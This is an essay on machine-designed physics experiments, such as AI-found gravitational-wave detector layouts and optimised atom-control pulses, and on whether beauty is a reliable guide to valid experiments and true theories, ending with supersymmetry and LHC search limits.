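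Caltech Experimental Gravity lists other omissions: thermal motion in the mirrors' suspensions, the changing gravitational pull of nearby matter, noise from the systems that keep the mirrors aligned, and instabilities in which light makes a mirror vibrate. Such low-frequency noise dominates below about 30 hertz, where the ten designs for early black holes are supposed to excel. Some designs in the catalogue beat Voyager even with seismic and thermal noise counted, and those deserve more confidence.

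Real parts also differ from their specifications. Krenn and colleagues changed one parameter at a time by 1% or 0.1%, then recovered most of the lost sensitivity by readjusting whatever operators could tune in a working detector, such as laser power. They also disturbed all the parameters at once, 100 times for each of the three designs, and judged the losses tolerable. Some beam splitters would need reflectivities accurate to about 0.1%. Searching for sturdy designs from the start would be better, but *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025) explains that this takes thousands of computationally intensive simulations.

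The objective function does not include money or building time. The team says most of the designs would not need new kilometre-long vacuum tubes, which would make them candidates for upgrades at the existing sites. But the all-purpose design has a filter cavity ten times as long as LIGO's current 300-metre one, and its two lasers would have to stay synchronised with a precision that may be beyond current technology. The team suggests splitting the beam from one laser instead.

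### How a search exploits its simulator

Urania tests each design at 100 separate frequencies. When the team used fewer, Urania returned designs with very narrow resonances at exactly the tested frequencies. Ten test points spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 20 to 5,000 hertz would each be about 85% higher than the last. A design could have a resonance one hertz wide at every point and get an excellent score, yet have almost no sensitivity across more than 99% of the band. With 100 points, a design would need many more resonances to score well this way, and it has a limited number of parts to produce them. Recalculating the finished design's sensitivity at frequencies between the test points would show whether it has this flaw.

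The search produced short cavities with high thermal noise in a similar way, although the simulator made no mistake in what it calculated. The score left out thermal noise, so it did not steer the search away from these designs. Leaving out an independent source of noise always makes a design look better than it is, and the effect is largest for the designs which that noise would harm most.

Even errors that are as likely to harm a design as to help it become a problem once a program picks the winners. Suppose a design's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that both follow bell curves across the candidates. The part of a winner's lead over the average that one should expect to be real is

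(spread of true quality)² / ((spread of true quality)² + (spread of errors)²)

If the two spreads are equal, half the lead is real. If the search moves into unfamiliar layouts where the errors are twice as large, only a fifth of the lead is real.

In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the simulator Finesse, because the network was far faster, and searched for designs with high predicted scores. They compare the resulting designs to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised until a network gives wrong outputs. After each round, they therefore ran the designs through Finesse and retrained the network on the corrected scores. For the largest grid, five rounds took about a day and produced a design about 200 times more sensitive than the best one found in five days of searching with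 Finesse alone. On the smallest grid, searching with Finesse alone did better.

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues could use Finesse to correct the network, but correcting Finesse itself requires a real detector. Their study also shows how easily a simulation can omit a real effect. They left Finesse's mirrors at the default mass, which is infinite, so light cannot push the mirrors and radiation-pressure noise disappears. That is reasonable for comparing search methods, but the sensitivities should not be read as forecasts for a real instrument.

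A second simulator, *Differometor* (2025), from Krenn's Artificial Scientist Lab, can optimise designs up to 160 times faster than Finesse. But its implementation "closely follows" Finesse, and Drori and Adhikari worked on it too. A disagreement between the two simulators probably means there is a programming error, but even if they agree, they may share a simplification, such as treating light as flat waves instead of beams with a width and shape. The developers warn in the documentation of *Differometor Benchmark*, a set of test problems built on this simulator, that anyone who beats Voyager without applying the physical limits "might be burning mirrors".

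Making small changes to a design's parameters reveals whether its score depends on an unrealistically exact setting. It cannot reveal a missing noise source, because the simulator leaves that noise out of the altered design as well. To find out how the missing noise affects the design, someone has to add it to the model or build the detector. Caltech Experimental Gravity suggests building a small prototype in the university's 40-metre interferometer laboratory. The prototype would not match LIGO's sensitivity, but it could show whether noise cancels as predicted and whether operators can keep the mirrors under control.

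Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026 has improved the search for designs more than the testing of them. Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT for Science*, had language models rewrite the search procedure, drawing on a library of 15,409 earlier designs. On eight layouts kept out of the library, the error score averaged 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best standard method. In one case the new procedure simplified the design by shutting down three branches of the detector that contributed almost nothing. These results all come from simulation, and Feng and colleagues say that tests with real measurements are still to come. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) describes a program that optimises detectors together with the analysis of their data, also in simulation and within limits that people set.

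### Is a familiar principle evidence?

Finding variational readout in the all-purpose design made the design much easier to accept. Whether that was justified depends on which flaw one suspects in the design.

A design's high score could come from a programming error in Finesse. Theorists derived variational readout on paper, so an advantage that came from a bug would match their scheme only by coincidence. Recognising a known principle in a design is therefore evidence that the design is sound, and this evidence is largely independent of the program. As a hypothetical example, if experts would recognise a known principle in 90% of sound designs and in 10% of those that owe their score to a bug, recognition would have a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a sound design.

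Recognising the principle does not help experts judge whether the simulator omits a source of noise. A design can carry out variational readout perfectly and still have thermal noise that hides the signal. Experts would recognise the principle in 90% of designs whether or not they had this fault, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The theory on paper is not an independent check, because it relies on the same quantum optics as the simulator, and nobody had tested the scheme experimentally.

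The months of analysis somewhat weaken even the evidence against a bug. Experts who look long enough may find that almost any complicated design resembles something in the literature. If they would find a resemblance in 60% of the buggy designs, the ratio drops from 9 to 1.5. A resemblance is stronger evidence when it leads to a prediction that could fail. The team tested such a prediction on the supernova design, which they thought worked by letting light move a pair of 10-gram mirrors. When they made all the masses in the simulator infinite, so that nothing could move, the signal fell about a thousandfold. This is good evidence that they had understood the simulated detector.

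Recognition also helps people see where a design might fail. Once the physicists knew that the filter cavity works by cancelling one fluctuation against another, they could see that losing light is a particular problem, because new quantum noise replaces the lost light and nothing cancels that noise. They can measure those losses in a real cavity long before anyone builds the whole detector.

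## An ugly control pulse and the value of beauty in experiments

Nobody has built a detector that Urania designed, but Aephraim Steinberg's group at the University of Toronto has tried a strange-looking solution found by a computer on real atoms. In *Quantum control of population transfer between vibrational states in an optical lattice*, Hallaji, Zhuang and colleagues (2015) cooled rubidium atoms to about ten millionths of a degree above absolute zero and held them in an optical lattice, a row of tiny wells that forms where two laser beams cross. An atom in a well can vibrate only at certain energy levels. The group wanted to move atoms from the lowest level to the next without sending any higher, because atoms at higher levels soon fall out of the lattice.

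They could shake the lattice back and forth and make the wells deeper or shallower. A control pulse is a schedule for doing both.

The group already had a pulse that made sense to them. Zhuang, Paul and colleagues (2012), in *Coherent control of population transfer between vibrational states in an optical lattice*, shook the lattice about 5,000 times a second, which lifts atoms by one level. Some atoms then climb another level and escape. Varying the depth of the wells at twice that frequency opens a different escape route, which takes atoms past the target in a single step. With the right timing the two routes cancel, like the two crystals in Zeilinger's experiment. If one route alone would lose a fraction A of the atoms and the other a fraction B, then in an idealised model the two together lose between

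A + B − 2√(AB) and A + B + 2√(AB).

With A and B both at 6%, the loss can be anything from zero to 24%. In the laboratory the cancellation was incomplete, partly because atoms also leaked into neighbouring wells. Even so, in the best case about 17 atoms reached the target for each one lost, 3.5 times as many as with shaking alone.

On a graph, this pulse is two smooth sine waves. The group also tried GRAPE (gradient ascent pulse engineering), a program that improves a pulse through repeated small adjustments, much as THESEUS does with the weights of its lines. Its pulse resembled the two sine waves, but with other frequencies mixed in and abrupt jumps at the start and end of the shaking.

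Hallaji and colleagues simulated both pulses for wells of one fixed depth, with every atom starting at the lowest level.

| Where the atoms end up | Two sine waves | GRAPE pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| Next level (the target) | 78.0% | 93.7% |
| Higher levels (lost) | 12.5% | 3.3% |

Steinberg later told the philosopher Michael Stuart that the group did not know why the "uglier" pulse worked better, or how far anyone could clean it up without spoiling it. *The Future Won't Be Pretty* (Stuart 2023) prints the two pulses side by side and credits them to the 2013 version of the paper by Zhuang's team, but the comparison is in the later paper by Hallaji and colleagues, which also offers part of an explanation. The sine waves already kept losses fairly low, so a similar cancellation may explain most of the performance of both pulses. It is still unclear why the two parts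 of the GRAPE pulse are a quarter of a cycle away from the timing that the group had found to be best.

On real atoms, the GRAPE pulse brought only 43.4 ± 2.7% to the target level. GRAPE had tuned the pulse for wells of a single depth, but the atoms sat in wells of many depths because laser beams are brighter in the middle. When the group added this spread to the simulation, the prediction fell from 93.7% to about 50%. The corrected simulation also predicted that about 15% of the atoms would escape, but the measured loss was under 3.3%, so the simulation was still incomplete.

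Of the techniques the group tested in the laboratory, GRAPE best combined high transfer with low loss. Sweeping the frequency of the shaking, a technique physicists understand well, lifted the same share of atoms, about 39% after a correction for starting conditions, but lost more atoms, 18.7%. The sweep was better by another measure, because it left more atoms at the target level than at the lowest one, which GRAPE never did.

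The ugly GRAPE pulse worked better under the conditions it was tuned for, but the sine waves coped better with some departures from them. In simulation, the GRAPE pulse lost around 70% of the atoms when the wells were 28% deeper than planned, while the sine waves kept losses below 40% at every depth shown.

### What scientists admire in an experiment

The philosophers Glenn Parsons and Alexander Rueger argued in 2000 that people's reasons for calling an experiment beautiful have changed. According to Ivanova's *The Aesthetic Value of Scientific Experiments* (2023), they held that people in the seventeenth century admired experiments for displaying the beauty of nature, and that from the middle of the nineteenth century scientists came to admire the design instead, especially its aptness. An apt experiment is "optimally suited to achieve its purpose".

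Ivanova agrees that aptness matters, but she thinks the deepest beauty lies in the relation between an experiment's design and the importance of what it establishes. In 1851 Léon Foucault hung a heavy brass ball from the dome of the Panthéon in Paris and let it swing over sand. The lines it traced slowly changed direction because the Earth was turning underneath. The pendulum was pleasant to watch, but Ivanova admires it mostly because a ball, a rope and some sand were enough to demonstrate the Earth's rotation, which people had long disputed.

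Her other main example is an experiment on how DNA copies itself, which Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl published in 1958. They grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen until the DNA was heavy as well, switched them to ordinary light nitrogen, and separated the DNA by density after each generation. Biologists had three theories of copying, and each predicted a different pattern:

| How DNA might copy itself | After one generation | After two generations |
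|---|---|---|
| The old double helix stays whole | half heavy, half light | a quarter heavy, three quarters light |
| Each new helix keeps one old strand | all intermediate | half intermediate, half light |
| Old and new pieces mix in every strand | all intermediate | all between intermediate and light |

The DNA followed the middle row. The design is apt because no two rows are the same, so any result would count against at least two theories. That is also why the result was good evidence, so calling an experiment beautiful for its aptness is partly a way of calling it a good test.

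*Beauty in Experiment*, by Ivanova, Ritz and colleagues, examines whether working scientists share these tastes. It draws on interviews, averaging 71 minutes, with 215 people in India, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States in 2021 and 2022. Nearly all were physicists and biologists. Scientists found beauty in what they studied, their equipment, the design of their experiments, the creativity it took, the importance of the results and, less often, in running the experiments.

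Several of the scientists connected beauty with simplicity, for practical reasons. A biologist whom the study calls Rishi said that a complicated experiment has more ways to go wrong, and that nobody can tell which factor produced the result. Max, a physicist, said that his supervisor crosses out any unnecessary mirror in his designs. Ben, another biologist, equated elegance with efficiency, since most scientists cannot do 40,000 repetitions and have to manage with 40 or 400. He also thought that a beautiful experiment could not have a trivial result.

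Other scientists were less inclined to describe their work as beautiful. Holly, a biologist, said she did not think about beauty when designing experiments, though she acknowledged that one could call a well-designed experiment beautiful. Peter, a physicist, called the daily practice of science "ugly or hideous" because so much of it is repetition.

The interviewers asked directly how much of a role beauty plays in science and recruited from people who had already agreed to a follow-up interview, so the study can't show how common each attitude is. No one checked whether the experiments that scientists found beautiful were more reliable than the rest. *Elegant Experiments* (2026) describes a survey of whether cognitive scientists would use aesthetic terms unprompted when describing a favourite experiment. Most of them mentioned simplicity when they explained what an elegant experiment was.

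Scientists in the interviews also valued being directly involved in the work. Murphy, Currie and Walsh (2024), in *Aesthetics and Agency in Experiments*, build a theory of good design around this. When Isaac Newton sent a narrow beam of sunlight through a prism, the accepted laws of optics implied a round patch of light on the screen, but the patch was about five times as long as it was wide. Newton could see the discrepancy himself, move the prism and look again. Murphy and colleagues contrast this with modern experiments that put much more distance between scientists and the result. A robot laboratory could increase that distance further without making its measurements less accurate.

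### Stuart's case against beauty as a guide

Stuart asks whether the aesthetic value of an experiment's design is any guide to its internal validity, meaning its ability to identify reliably how one variable affects another. By aesthetic value he means the pleasure of experiencing the design first-hand, on paper, in the laboratory or in the imagination. He sets out five possible relations between the two:

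| Relation | What it says | Stuart's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A design's beauty tells us nothing about its validity | Leaves it open |
| Proportionality | More beauty generally brings more validity | Rejects it, but keeps a weaker version about understanding |
| Necessity | Every valid design is beautiful | Rejects it |
| Sufficiency | Every beautiful design is valid | Rejects it |
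| Necessity and sufficiency | A design is valid if and only if it is beautiful | Rejects it |

His argument grew out of an exchange with Steinberg in 2021. Steinberg had used the word "gorgeous" in Scientific American about an experiment that came out of MELVIN's work. When Stuart asked why, Steinberg first praised the "rhythm" and "cadence" of its series of interferometers and said it achieved something nobody had known how to do. Then he began to separate the program's contribution from the human one. The experiment he had in mind was a chip, and people had worked out how to make it. He now thought the part the program had designed was probably less elegant than many simple setups designed by humans.

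Steinberg also said that the pulses optimisation programs produce for quantum systems usually look like "a godawful mess that happens to work". Sometimes a physicist can recognise a familiar technique underneath and see that the mess is only noise. In other cases, he believed, nobody has a clean solution that works as well.

Stuart concludes that AI designs are typically ugly. He thinks this is because the programs search through huge numbers of possibilities or adjust numbers until a score is good enough, and nothing in the code favours designs that people enjoy. He thinks adding such a preference would be a mistake because it would rule out some solutions. Scientists also tend to use these programs on problems with many variables, where a simple answer is less likely.

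Stuart's evidence that MELVIN's own design was ugly is thin. Steinberg said only that it was "probably" less elegant, and his remark about a mess referred to pulses. GRAPE's pulse is a better example of ugliness, but it is a worse example of internal validity because it moves atoms between levels and does not by itself test what causes what. It was also the less robust of the two when the wells were too deep, and Stuart himself counts robustness as part of validity.

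Ugly machine designs cannot refute sufficiency, because sufficiency is a claim about beautiful designs. Stuart dismisses sufficiency, saying that nobody believes simplicity or clarity guarantees a good experiment. One counterexample is a drug trial that gives everyone the pill and counts how many recover. It is very simple, but it cannot distinguish recoveries caused by the drug from those that would have happened anyway. If sufficiency fails, the last relation in the table fails too.

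The view that beauty is necessary has more support. Nathan and Brancaccio call elegance a benchmark that separates good science from bad, alongside accuracy, generality and testability. Stuart considers two arguments for this view. The first is that without beauty, scientists would have no motivation to do science. He replies that in one international survey 62% of scientists said beauty had motivated them to enter science, so for 38% it had not. He adds that a robot scientist needs only electricity. One such robot, Adam, planned and ran its own experiments on yeast genes and discovered what some of them do.

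The other argument is that people can understand an experiment only if it has some beauty. Stuart builds it from the work of two philosophers, neither of whom makes that claim. In *Epistemic Gatekeepers*, Elgin holds that aesthetic factors regulate which theories, models and experiments scientists find acceptable, though she sees no reason to think that these factors lead to truth. Ivanova has argued that a preference for beauty is deeply ingrained in human thinking and reflects people's intellectual interests and capacities, which would explain why scientists keep it even when their best theories do not satisfy it.

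Stuart replies that people can understand complicated, ugly things, even if they do not enjoy it, and that machines can carry out experiments no human understands. Stuart adds that understanding is not the main thing scientists want from a design. They can establish its validity in other ways, such as measuring how far the signal stands out from the noise, disturbing the setup to see if the result survives, and making sure the system is isolated.

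The first reply alone defeats the argument. The robot, Adam, helps less than it might seem to, because researchers checked its discoveries by hand and people still had to understand the checks. Stuart is right that a design can be valid even if nobody understands it, but understanding a design can help people know that it is valid, as it did with the filter cavity in Urania's all-purpose detector.

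Stuart argues against proportionality on the grounds that improving scientists' mood or comprehension is not the same as improving the design. Music in the laboratory might make people work better, but it would not make that particular experiment a better test. He adds that ugly AI designs tend to have more epistemic value overall than human designs for the same purpose, and that this is why scientists use them. He keeps a weaker version of proportionality, that uglier designs will usually be harder for people to understand.

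### Counting the ugly designs that fail

A single ugly design that works is enough to show that beauty isn't necessary. Beauty could still be evidence that a design will work, if beautiful designs fail less often than ugly ones.

Suppose that 100 ugly designs have worked, and that half of all elegant designs work. If scientists tried 200 ugly designs, half of those worked too, and elegance doesn't predict success. If they tried 10,000, only 1% worked, and an elegant design is 50 times as likely to work. A philosopher who collected only the successful ugly designs would have the same 100 examples in both cases, and couldn't tell from them whether elegance predicts success.

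Stuart's point about why scientists use AI designs has this problem, since they use the designs that passed and forget the others. Most of the setups that MELVIN rejected were probably no prettier than the ones it kept, but nobody sorted them by appearance, so they don't settle the question either. Researchers could collect better data without much difficulty by mixing designs that passed with designs that failed and asking physicists to rate their elegance without knowing which was which.

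The answer might differ from one aesthetic property to another, which Stuart acknowledges but leaves aside. Rishi's reason for liking simplicity, for example, is also a reason to expect fewer faults. If each part of an experiment has an independent 2% chance of a fault, a setup with 10 parts has an 82% chance of having none, and a setup with 50 parts has a 36% chance. This applies to a robot's experiments as much as to a person's. But extra parts can remove errors. When Albert Michelson tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, he covered the arms of his interferometer with paper boxes to keep the temperature steady. Ivanova counts the experiment among the beautiful ones, and the boxes made it more trustworthy.

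Ugliness might also be a warning, because intricate detail in an optimised design can mean that the program fitted it too closely to the exact conditions it was given. The GRAPE pulse was sensitive to the depth of the wells, although one example is not enough to establish that messy pulses are generally more sensitive. Removing its extra frequencies one at a time and simulating the remaining pulse at several depths would show which frequencies helped and which made it fragile.

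### Why machines end up with the arcane designs

Steinberg gave Stuart another reason why machine designs look ugly. People are likely to stumble upon elegant solutions themselves, so they need a computer mainly for the arcane ones. He also told Quanta Magazine that thousands of people had thought hard about LIGO for 40 years, so anything new from a program is something all of them had missed.

This is a selection effect, and invented numbers show how large it can be. Suppose 1,000 designs would work in some field, 400 of them elegant and 600 arcane, and people find 90% of the elegant ones and 20% of the arcane ones. Then 75% of the designs they find are elegant, although only 40% of the designs that would work are.

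| | Elegant | Arcane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs that work | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Found by people | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| Left for machines | 40 | 480 | 520 |

Of the 520 designs left for machines, 480 (92%) are arcane, so a program with no bias against elegance would still produce mostly arcane designs.

The 92% would be the same whether or not elegance is good evidence that a design will work, because the table counts only designs that do. Suppose the 400 elegant designs that work come from 800 elegant candidates, and the 600 arcane ones from 6,000. An elegant candidate then has a 50% chance of working and an arcane one 10%, so elegance is very good evidence. If there are 4,000 elegant candidates instead, both kinds have a 10% chance and elegance is no evidence at all. Machines are left with the same 520 designs in both cases, so we can't infer from the ugliness of their successful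 designs whether elegance is good evidence.

The same numbers also give Stuart some support. Suppose elegance is a good sign, and 400 of 800 elegant candidates work. People find and publish 360 of the successes but do not publish the failures, so a program may still consider all 400 failures. Only 40 of the remaining 440 elegant candidates work, or about 9%, compared with 480 of the 5,880 arcane candidates, or about 8%. In a field that people have searched thoroughly, elegance could therefore lose nearly all its value as a sign, even if it was a good one at the start. Elegance would keep its value if people also recorded their failures and removed them from the search.

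If this account is right, machine designs should look less strange in young fields, where people have found fewer of the elegant designs. If people had found only half of the elegant designs and still 20% of the arcane ones, 71% of the remaining designs would be arcane instead of 92%. No one seems to have tested this prediction.

However, simple designs can escape people for a long time. Physicists missed PyTheus's simpler alternative to the 1993 entanglement-swapping scheme for decades, believing that the parts it leaves out were necessary. Steinberg's rule seems to hold for elegant solutions where people are already looking.

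Stuart also says that scientists have no motive to write programs that produce beautiful designs. Krenn's group had one. They wanted to understand the results, so THESEUS prunes its designs. This makes them simpler, and simplicity is the part of beauty that many scientists mention first. A program that searches freely and simplifies afterwards also avoids ruling out good solutions, which was Stuart's worry.

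### Whether taste will adapt

If AI designs keep working, scientists might come to find them beautiful. The philosopher James McAllister has argued that scientists' taste in theories follows success, and Ivanova illustrates the idea with the Eiffel Tower. French artists protested against it in 1887, calling it a "black factory chimney", but it became a symbol of beautiful modern architecture.

Stuart expects taste to change somewhat, but not this much. He thinks the preference for simplicity, symmetry and clarity is too deep in human psychology to reverse in the foreseeable future. Baroque art may look overloaded at first, but people who study it closely find details that are elegant in themselves. He argues that a design nobody intended to be clear or orderly offers no such reward. He admits that people have learned to value contemporary art that looks much like AI output, but he thinks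 scientists mean something different when they call an experiment beautiful.

He may be underestimating how much depends on understanding. Krenn thought MELVIN's ten-level solution was a bug until he saw what it was equivalent to. The experiment Steinberg called gorgeous grew out of that solution. Taste could adapt this way, one design at a time, without anyone giving up a preference for clarity. But people would then find a design beautiful only after it was explained, so beauty could not help them judge a design they did not yet understand.

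## Particle physics and beauty as a sign of a true theory

Some physicists treat a theory's beauty as evidence that it is true. The best-documented test of this comes from particle physics. For decades theorists had little new data to help them choose between their proposals, and many favoured supersymmetry, which they found unusually beautiful. They predicted where its new particles should appear. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a proton collider near Geneva, began collecting data on this in 2010 and has found none of them.

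### What Dirac and Penrose claimed

Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum mechanics, made the boldest version of the claim. In a 1963 article quoted in the Mathematical Association of America's *Dirac, Paul Adrien Maurice (1902-1984)*, he wrote that beauty in an equation matters more than having it "fit experiment". His example was Erwin Schrödinger, whose first wave equation obeyed Einstein's special relativity but gave wrong results for hydrogen. Schrödinger held it back and later published a version that ignored relativity. Dirac thought Schrödinger should have trusted the first equation, since a disagreement with experiment may come from a minor detail that later work will clear up.

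The missing feature was the electron's spin. Without it, the equation makes the splitting of hydrogen's second energy level about 2.7 times too wide. Physicists still use the equation for particles without spin, but they needed a different one for electrons.

Dirac found it himself in 1928, and it is much better evidence for his view. In special relativity a particle's energy E, momentum p and mass m obey, in suitable units,

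E² = p² + m².

Dirac wanted an equation containing E rather than its square. For motion along one line, that means E = αp + βm for some α and β. Squaring this gives

E² = α²p² + (αβ + βα)pm + β²m²,

which agrees with the first equation only if α² and β² are both 1 and αβ + βα is 0. No ordinary numbers satisfy these conditions. Matrices (grids of numbers) can, because multiplying them in a different order can give a different answer. In three dimensions the matrices need four rows, so the electron's wave has four parts. These account for the two directions of spin, which Dirac had not put in, and for a positively charged twin of the electron, which Carl Anderson discovered in 1932. Dirac later called the faith in beautiful equations that he shared with Schrödinger "a very profitable religion", in a passage that Europlex's *Paul Dirac* reproduces.

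Dirac had the same faith in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In *Dirac and the Aesthetic Evaluation of Theories*, McAllister quotes him as saying that if observations had contradicted it, he would have kept the theory and blamed some secondary feature of its application. McAllister thinks there is a reasonable argument for this. An experiment tests a theory together with assumptions about the instruments and the objects involved, so a failure shows that something is wrong but not what. Scientists need some other way to decide what to give up, and Dirac chose beauty. McAllister admits that Dirac never properly explained why beauty should have this role.

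Astronomers faced such a choice twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept Newton's simple law of gravity and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. When Mercury strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist. Newton's law was inaccurate in this case, and general relativity explained Mercury's motion.

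Dirac also rejected quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light that physicists still use, because he found it ugly. Its calculations produce infinite values that physicists have to remove by a procedure called renormalisation. Dirac accepted that the results agreed with experiment to within a few parts per million, but he called the theory "ugly and incomplete".

The mathematician and Nobel laureate Roger Penrose makes a more modest claim. In Why Are We Here's interview *Roger Penrose*, he calls beauty "a clear guide to truth", and National Catholic Register's *Truth Is Recognized By Its Beauty* quotes him as saying that a beautiful idea is much more likely to be correct than an ugly one. According to Scientific American's *Truth and beauty in science*, the science writer Philip Ball has argued that beauty's successes as a guide are anecdotal. Ivanova's *Aesthetic Values in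 Science* gives Kaluza–Klein theory as an example of a beautiful theory that was false. Physicists found beauty in the way it unified gravity with other forces.

### Why physicists expected new particles

The Standard Model is the accepted theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity. Its last missing particle, the Higgs boson, turned up at the LHC in 2012 with a mass of 125 GeV. (A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is roughly the mass of a proton.) In quantum theory, the Higgs boson's interactions with other particles shift its mass, so that

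(measured mass)² = starting value + quantum corrections.

*Rare and Experimentally Challenging Supersymmetry Signatures* (Jeanty and Lee, 2026) gives rough figures. The left side is about 10⁴ GeV². The corrections grow with the square of the energy at which new physics appears. If nothing new appears below about 10¹⁸ GeV, where quantum effects of gravity become important, the corrections are about 10³⁶ GeV². The starting value must then cancel them to one part in 10³², as if two unrelated 37-digit numbers shared their first 32 digits. Physicists call a theory natural if it needs no such coincidence.

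Supersymmetry makes most of the corrections cancel automatically. Particles are either fermions, such as electrons and quarks, or bosons, such as photons. The theory gives every fermion a boson partner and every boson a fermion partner, and the two partners shift the Higgs mass in opposite directions. The cancellation can't be perfect, because that would require superpartners as light as the known particles, and experiments would have found those long ago. By the same rough rule, superpartners with masses of 1,000 GeV leave corrections of about 10⁶ GeV², which need a coincidence of one part in 100, while superpartners at 10,000 GeV need a coincidence of one part in 10,000.

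Supersymmetry had other attractions. In 1975 three theorists proved that it was the only way to extend the symmetries of space and time by combining them with another kind of symmetry. It offered a candidate for dark matter, allowed the strengths of three forces to meet at one value at high energy, and fitted into string theory. Branahl (2024), in *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics*, calls it a prime example of elegance, meaning a simple idea with surprisingly rich consequences.

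Physicists used naturalness to estimate the masses of the superpartners, since supersymmetry's beauty did not imply any particular mass. The simplest estimate was around 100 GeV. Jeanty and Lee defend a figure closer to 1,000 GeV, because similar reasoning had correctly placed the rho meson and the charm quark at about ten times a known energy scale. Both figures were within the LHC's range. Sekmen (2025), in *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2*, recalls that physicists working on CMS, one of the collider's two large general-purpose detectors, had "high expectations" when the first data arrived.

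### What the collider found

In most versions of supersymmetry, collisions produce superpartners in pairs. Each decays into ordinary particles and the lightest superpartner, which escapes unseen, so physicists look for collisions in which the visible momentum doesn't balance. They then compare the number of such events with the number the Standard Model predicts. If a version should produce three events on average and no other process can imitate them, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%. Seeing none therefore excludes that version at what physicists call 95% confidence.

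Greco's *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (2026) reports limits from the other general-purpose detector. The CMS Collaboration's *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production in final states* (2026) gives limits for particles that the collider produces more rarely. Neither paper reports a significant excess of events.

| Superpartner | Masses excluded up to | Detector |
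|---|---|---|
| Gluino (partner of the gluon) | 2,250 GeV | ATLAS |
| Squarks (partners of the lighter quarks) | 1,700 GeV | ATLAS |
| Top squark (partner of the top quark) | 1,230 GeV | ATLAS |
| Charginos (partners of charged bosons) | 1,120 GeV | CMS |
| Sleptons (partners of electrons and muons) | 700 GeV | CMS |

Most of these limits come from collisions recorded between 2015 and 2018. The ATLAS Collaboration's *Search for direct pair production of top squarks in pp collisions* (2026) added data from 2022 and 2023, which helped to raise the limit for one kind of decay by about 10%, to 1,060 GeV. The LHC shut down for a major upgrade in June 2026, as Banks (2026) reports in *CERN says Large Hadron Collider has 'exceeded every expectation'*, so there will be no new collisions for some time.

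The table gives the highest masses each search could exclude, based on simplified models with only a few new particles and one way of decaying. Takahashi (2026), in *Supersymmetric model assumptions*, warns that such limits should be treated with "extreme care". If a superpartner decays in the assumed way only half the time, both members of a pair do so in only a quarter of events. For some combinations of masses, the new CMS search excludes top squarks only up to 500–540 GeV. A simplified model can also make a limit too weak. *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model* (2026) calculates that the squark limit rises above 2,400 GeV if the gluino is heavier than the squarks but no more than about three times as heavy.

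The searches should lower belief in some versions of supersymmetry more than in others. Suppose that in 2010 a physicist put the chance that superpartners existed within the LHC's reach at 25%, the chance that they existed only far beyond it at 25%, and the chance that they did not exist at 50%. Suppose also that the searches would have detected 80% of the versions within reach. After the searches find nothing, the probability of superpartners within reach falls from 25% to about 6%, but the probability that supersymmetry is true at some energy falls only from 50% to about 38%. Branahl calls the theory "probably falsified". Jeanty and Lee still find superpartners near 1,000 GeV a compelling possibility, though these would have to be rare or hard to detect.

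The result counts most directly against naturalness, which physicists used to decide where to look. Supersymmetry would be just as elegant if its particles were a trillion times too heavy for any collider. But its beauty also persuaded many physicists to take it seriously for about forty years before the LHC could test it, and the LHC has so far found no evidence for it.

### How successful theories shape taste

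*Beauty and Revolution in Science* (McAllister 1996) attributes such confidence to what McAllister calls the aesthetic induction, in which a scientific community values each property of theories in proportion to the success of past theories that had it. If symmetrical theories keep succeeding, physicists come to find symmetry beautiful and expect it in the next theory.

Taste formed this way contains real information, but about old problems. Suppose a community values a property by the share of its last ten successful theories that had it, which is 80%. It then moves into a new field where only 20% of successful theories have the property. After five successes there, the last ten theories include four old ones and one new one with the property, so the community still values it at 50%, although the right figure for the new field is 20%. McAllister (1989) writes in *Truth and Beauty in Scientific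 Reason* that aesthetic criteria "lag behind" the progress of theories.

Astronomers' preference for circles served them fairly well until they had more precise data. From antiquity to Copernicus, they built the paths of the planets out of uniform circular motions. McAllister regards Copernicus as having returned to an old taste and Johannes Kepler, who replaced the circles with ellipses in 1609, as having broken with it. Circles fit rougher data fairly well because the orbit of Mars, for example, is only about 0.4% narrower than it is long, although the Sun lies noticeably off centre. But Kepler had Tycho Brahe's unusually precise observations, and his best circular model missed some of them by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon.

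Branahl also concludes from this case that people may look for symmetry in the wrong place. The shape of an orbit depends on how a planet happened to form and isn't a basic feature of nature. Newton's law of gravity has a symmetry that the orbits lack, since it is the same in every direction.

McAllister thinks that a scientific community would eventually discover a lasting connection between some aesthetic property and a theory's success if there were one, but that the evidence so far does not show that anyone has found it. Ivanova adds that scientists sometimes don't come to find a successful theory beautiful. Quantum mechanics and the Standard Model have been highly successful for decades, yet many physicists still find them displeasing. Others disagree. Branahl quotes Stephen Hawking calling the Standard Model "ugly and ad hoc", and Steven Weinberg finding in it the same sense of inevitability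 as in a great piece of music. If two leading physicists can disagree this much about one theory, its beauty can't be very strong evidence for or against its truth.

### The case against beauty

The best-known criticism is in *Lost in Math* (2018), where the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that physicists' aesthetic preferences have become a bias, leading them to spend years on unproductive theories and neglect others. Schwichtenberg, in *The unreasonable effectiveness of beauty in science*, agrees with her about naturalness, noting that physicists have proposed hundreds of solutions to naturalness problems without evidence that any of them describes nature.

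Branahl examines simplicity, symmetry, elegance and inevitability, and argues that the last three all come down to a desire for simplicity. He distinguishes contextual simplicity, which means choosing the simpler of two theories that explain the same observations, from idealised simplicity, which means wanting a simpler theory even when the existing one fits the data and has no simpler rival. Hawking's complaint that the Standard Model contains 24 numbers that nobody can derive from basic principles was of the second kind, because for half a century nobody has offered a simpler theory that works as well.
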